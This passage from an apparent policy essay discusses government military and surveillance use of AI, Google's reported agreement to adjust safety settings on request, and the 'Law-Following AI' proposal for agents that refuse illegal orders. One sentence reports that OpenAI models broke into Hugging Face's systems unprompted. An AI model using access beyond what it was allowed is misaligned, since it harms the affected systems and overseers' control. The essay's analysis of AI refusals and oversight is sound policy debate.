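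Google reportedly gave up more. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that in April Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, complained in a post that Google "can't veto usage" (quoted at greater length in Fortune, 2026). If the government can have a filter changed whenever it asks, the filter restrains individual employees but not the department's leaders. Restraining employees still has some value, because many abuses of surveillance data have come from individuals, such as agents who ran improper searches.

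The Pentagon has a reasonable case against refusals. A mistaken refusal that would only annoy an office worker could delay a rescue, and an officer can't appeal to a software company in the middle of an operation. As a compromise, the system could allow disputed requests but send a record of each to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a court. This would protect people less than blocking the requests, because the surveillance would happen before anyone reviewed it. But it would remove the objection to a corporate veto, and it would produce the kind of record that helped bring the FBI's searches under better control.

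### Agents that obey the law

Another approach is to take the limits from public law instead of a company's policy. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The agents would have to follow the core of constitutional and criminal law and basic rules on injuring others, but not every minor rule. A government agency would have to show that an agent meets this standard before using it in a sensitive role.

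The alternative has been called an "AI henchman", an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that helps the user and is unlikely to bring trouble. Human officials sometimes behave this way too, but fear of prison or their own conscience can restrain them. In 2004, senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over the NSA's secret program, and President Bush changed it. If obedient software had staffed the department, far fewer people could have threatened to resign.

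Compensation may also be harder to get when an AI agent causes the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the law applies only to a "person" and the state is often immune. A refusal built into the agent would prevent the injury.

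AI models probably know enough law that having them enforce legal limits on their own use is worth trying. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades three years later. But exam questions supply the facts, whereas an AI agent working for a government would often have only its user's account of them. A user who wanted an illegal search could claim to have a warrant.

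The law can also be unclear. An AI agent could rely on its own reading, which might be eccentric, or it could predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude cases won improperly, such as by bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Prediction works poorly for rules that seldom reach a court, including many of the rules on intelligence work. An AI agent asked to install one of the FBI's secret wiretaps in 1941 would have had little to base a prediction on.

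A harder problem is that the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, a job usually left to the Justice Department. AI agents required to accept those interpretations would have carried out the warrantless wiretapping of 2001, because government lawyers had declared it legal. Letting agents reject them might be unconstitutional, since software would then be overruling the president's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. Congress could perhaps tell agents to ignore any interpretation that the government had not shown to a court or to the intelligence committees. A president could still be wrong, but the rule would limit the secrecy that was a large part of the problem in both 1940 and 2001.

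Giving an AI agent the power to refuse would also give authority to whoever trains it. Developers would have to decide whether the agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, a question on which judges disagree, as those on the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. If Anthropic or OpenAI decided this privately, Hegseth's complaint that companies are overruling elected officials would be stronger than it was against a contract term. Public standards and outside testing would return much of the authority to Congress and the courts.

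Courts could then become too powerful, since one judge's ruling might change the behavior of every government AI agent overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of three judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel's mistaken ruling would still reach every agent at once, whereas human officials tend to apply a new ruling unevenly.

Developers may also be unable to make AI systems obey the law reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether the proposal is technically feasible. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. An agent that follows the law in tests might still break it in situations the testers didn't foresee.

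LawAI points out that even a perfectly reliable law-following AI cannot prevent the use of loopholes, because using them is legal. In one of its examples, a system combines purchased data, public camera footage and mortgage applications to find people who may have committed crimes. It would probably find thousands, and a government could choose to investigate only its opponents. A law-following agent would refuse to tap an opponent's phone without a warrant, but it might well agree to buy the same person's location history, which no court has forbidden.
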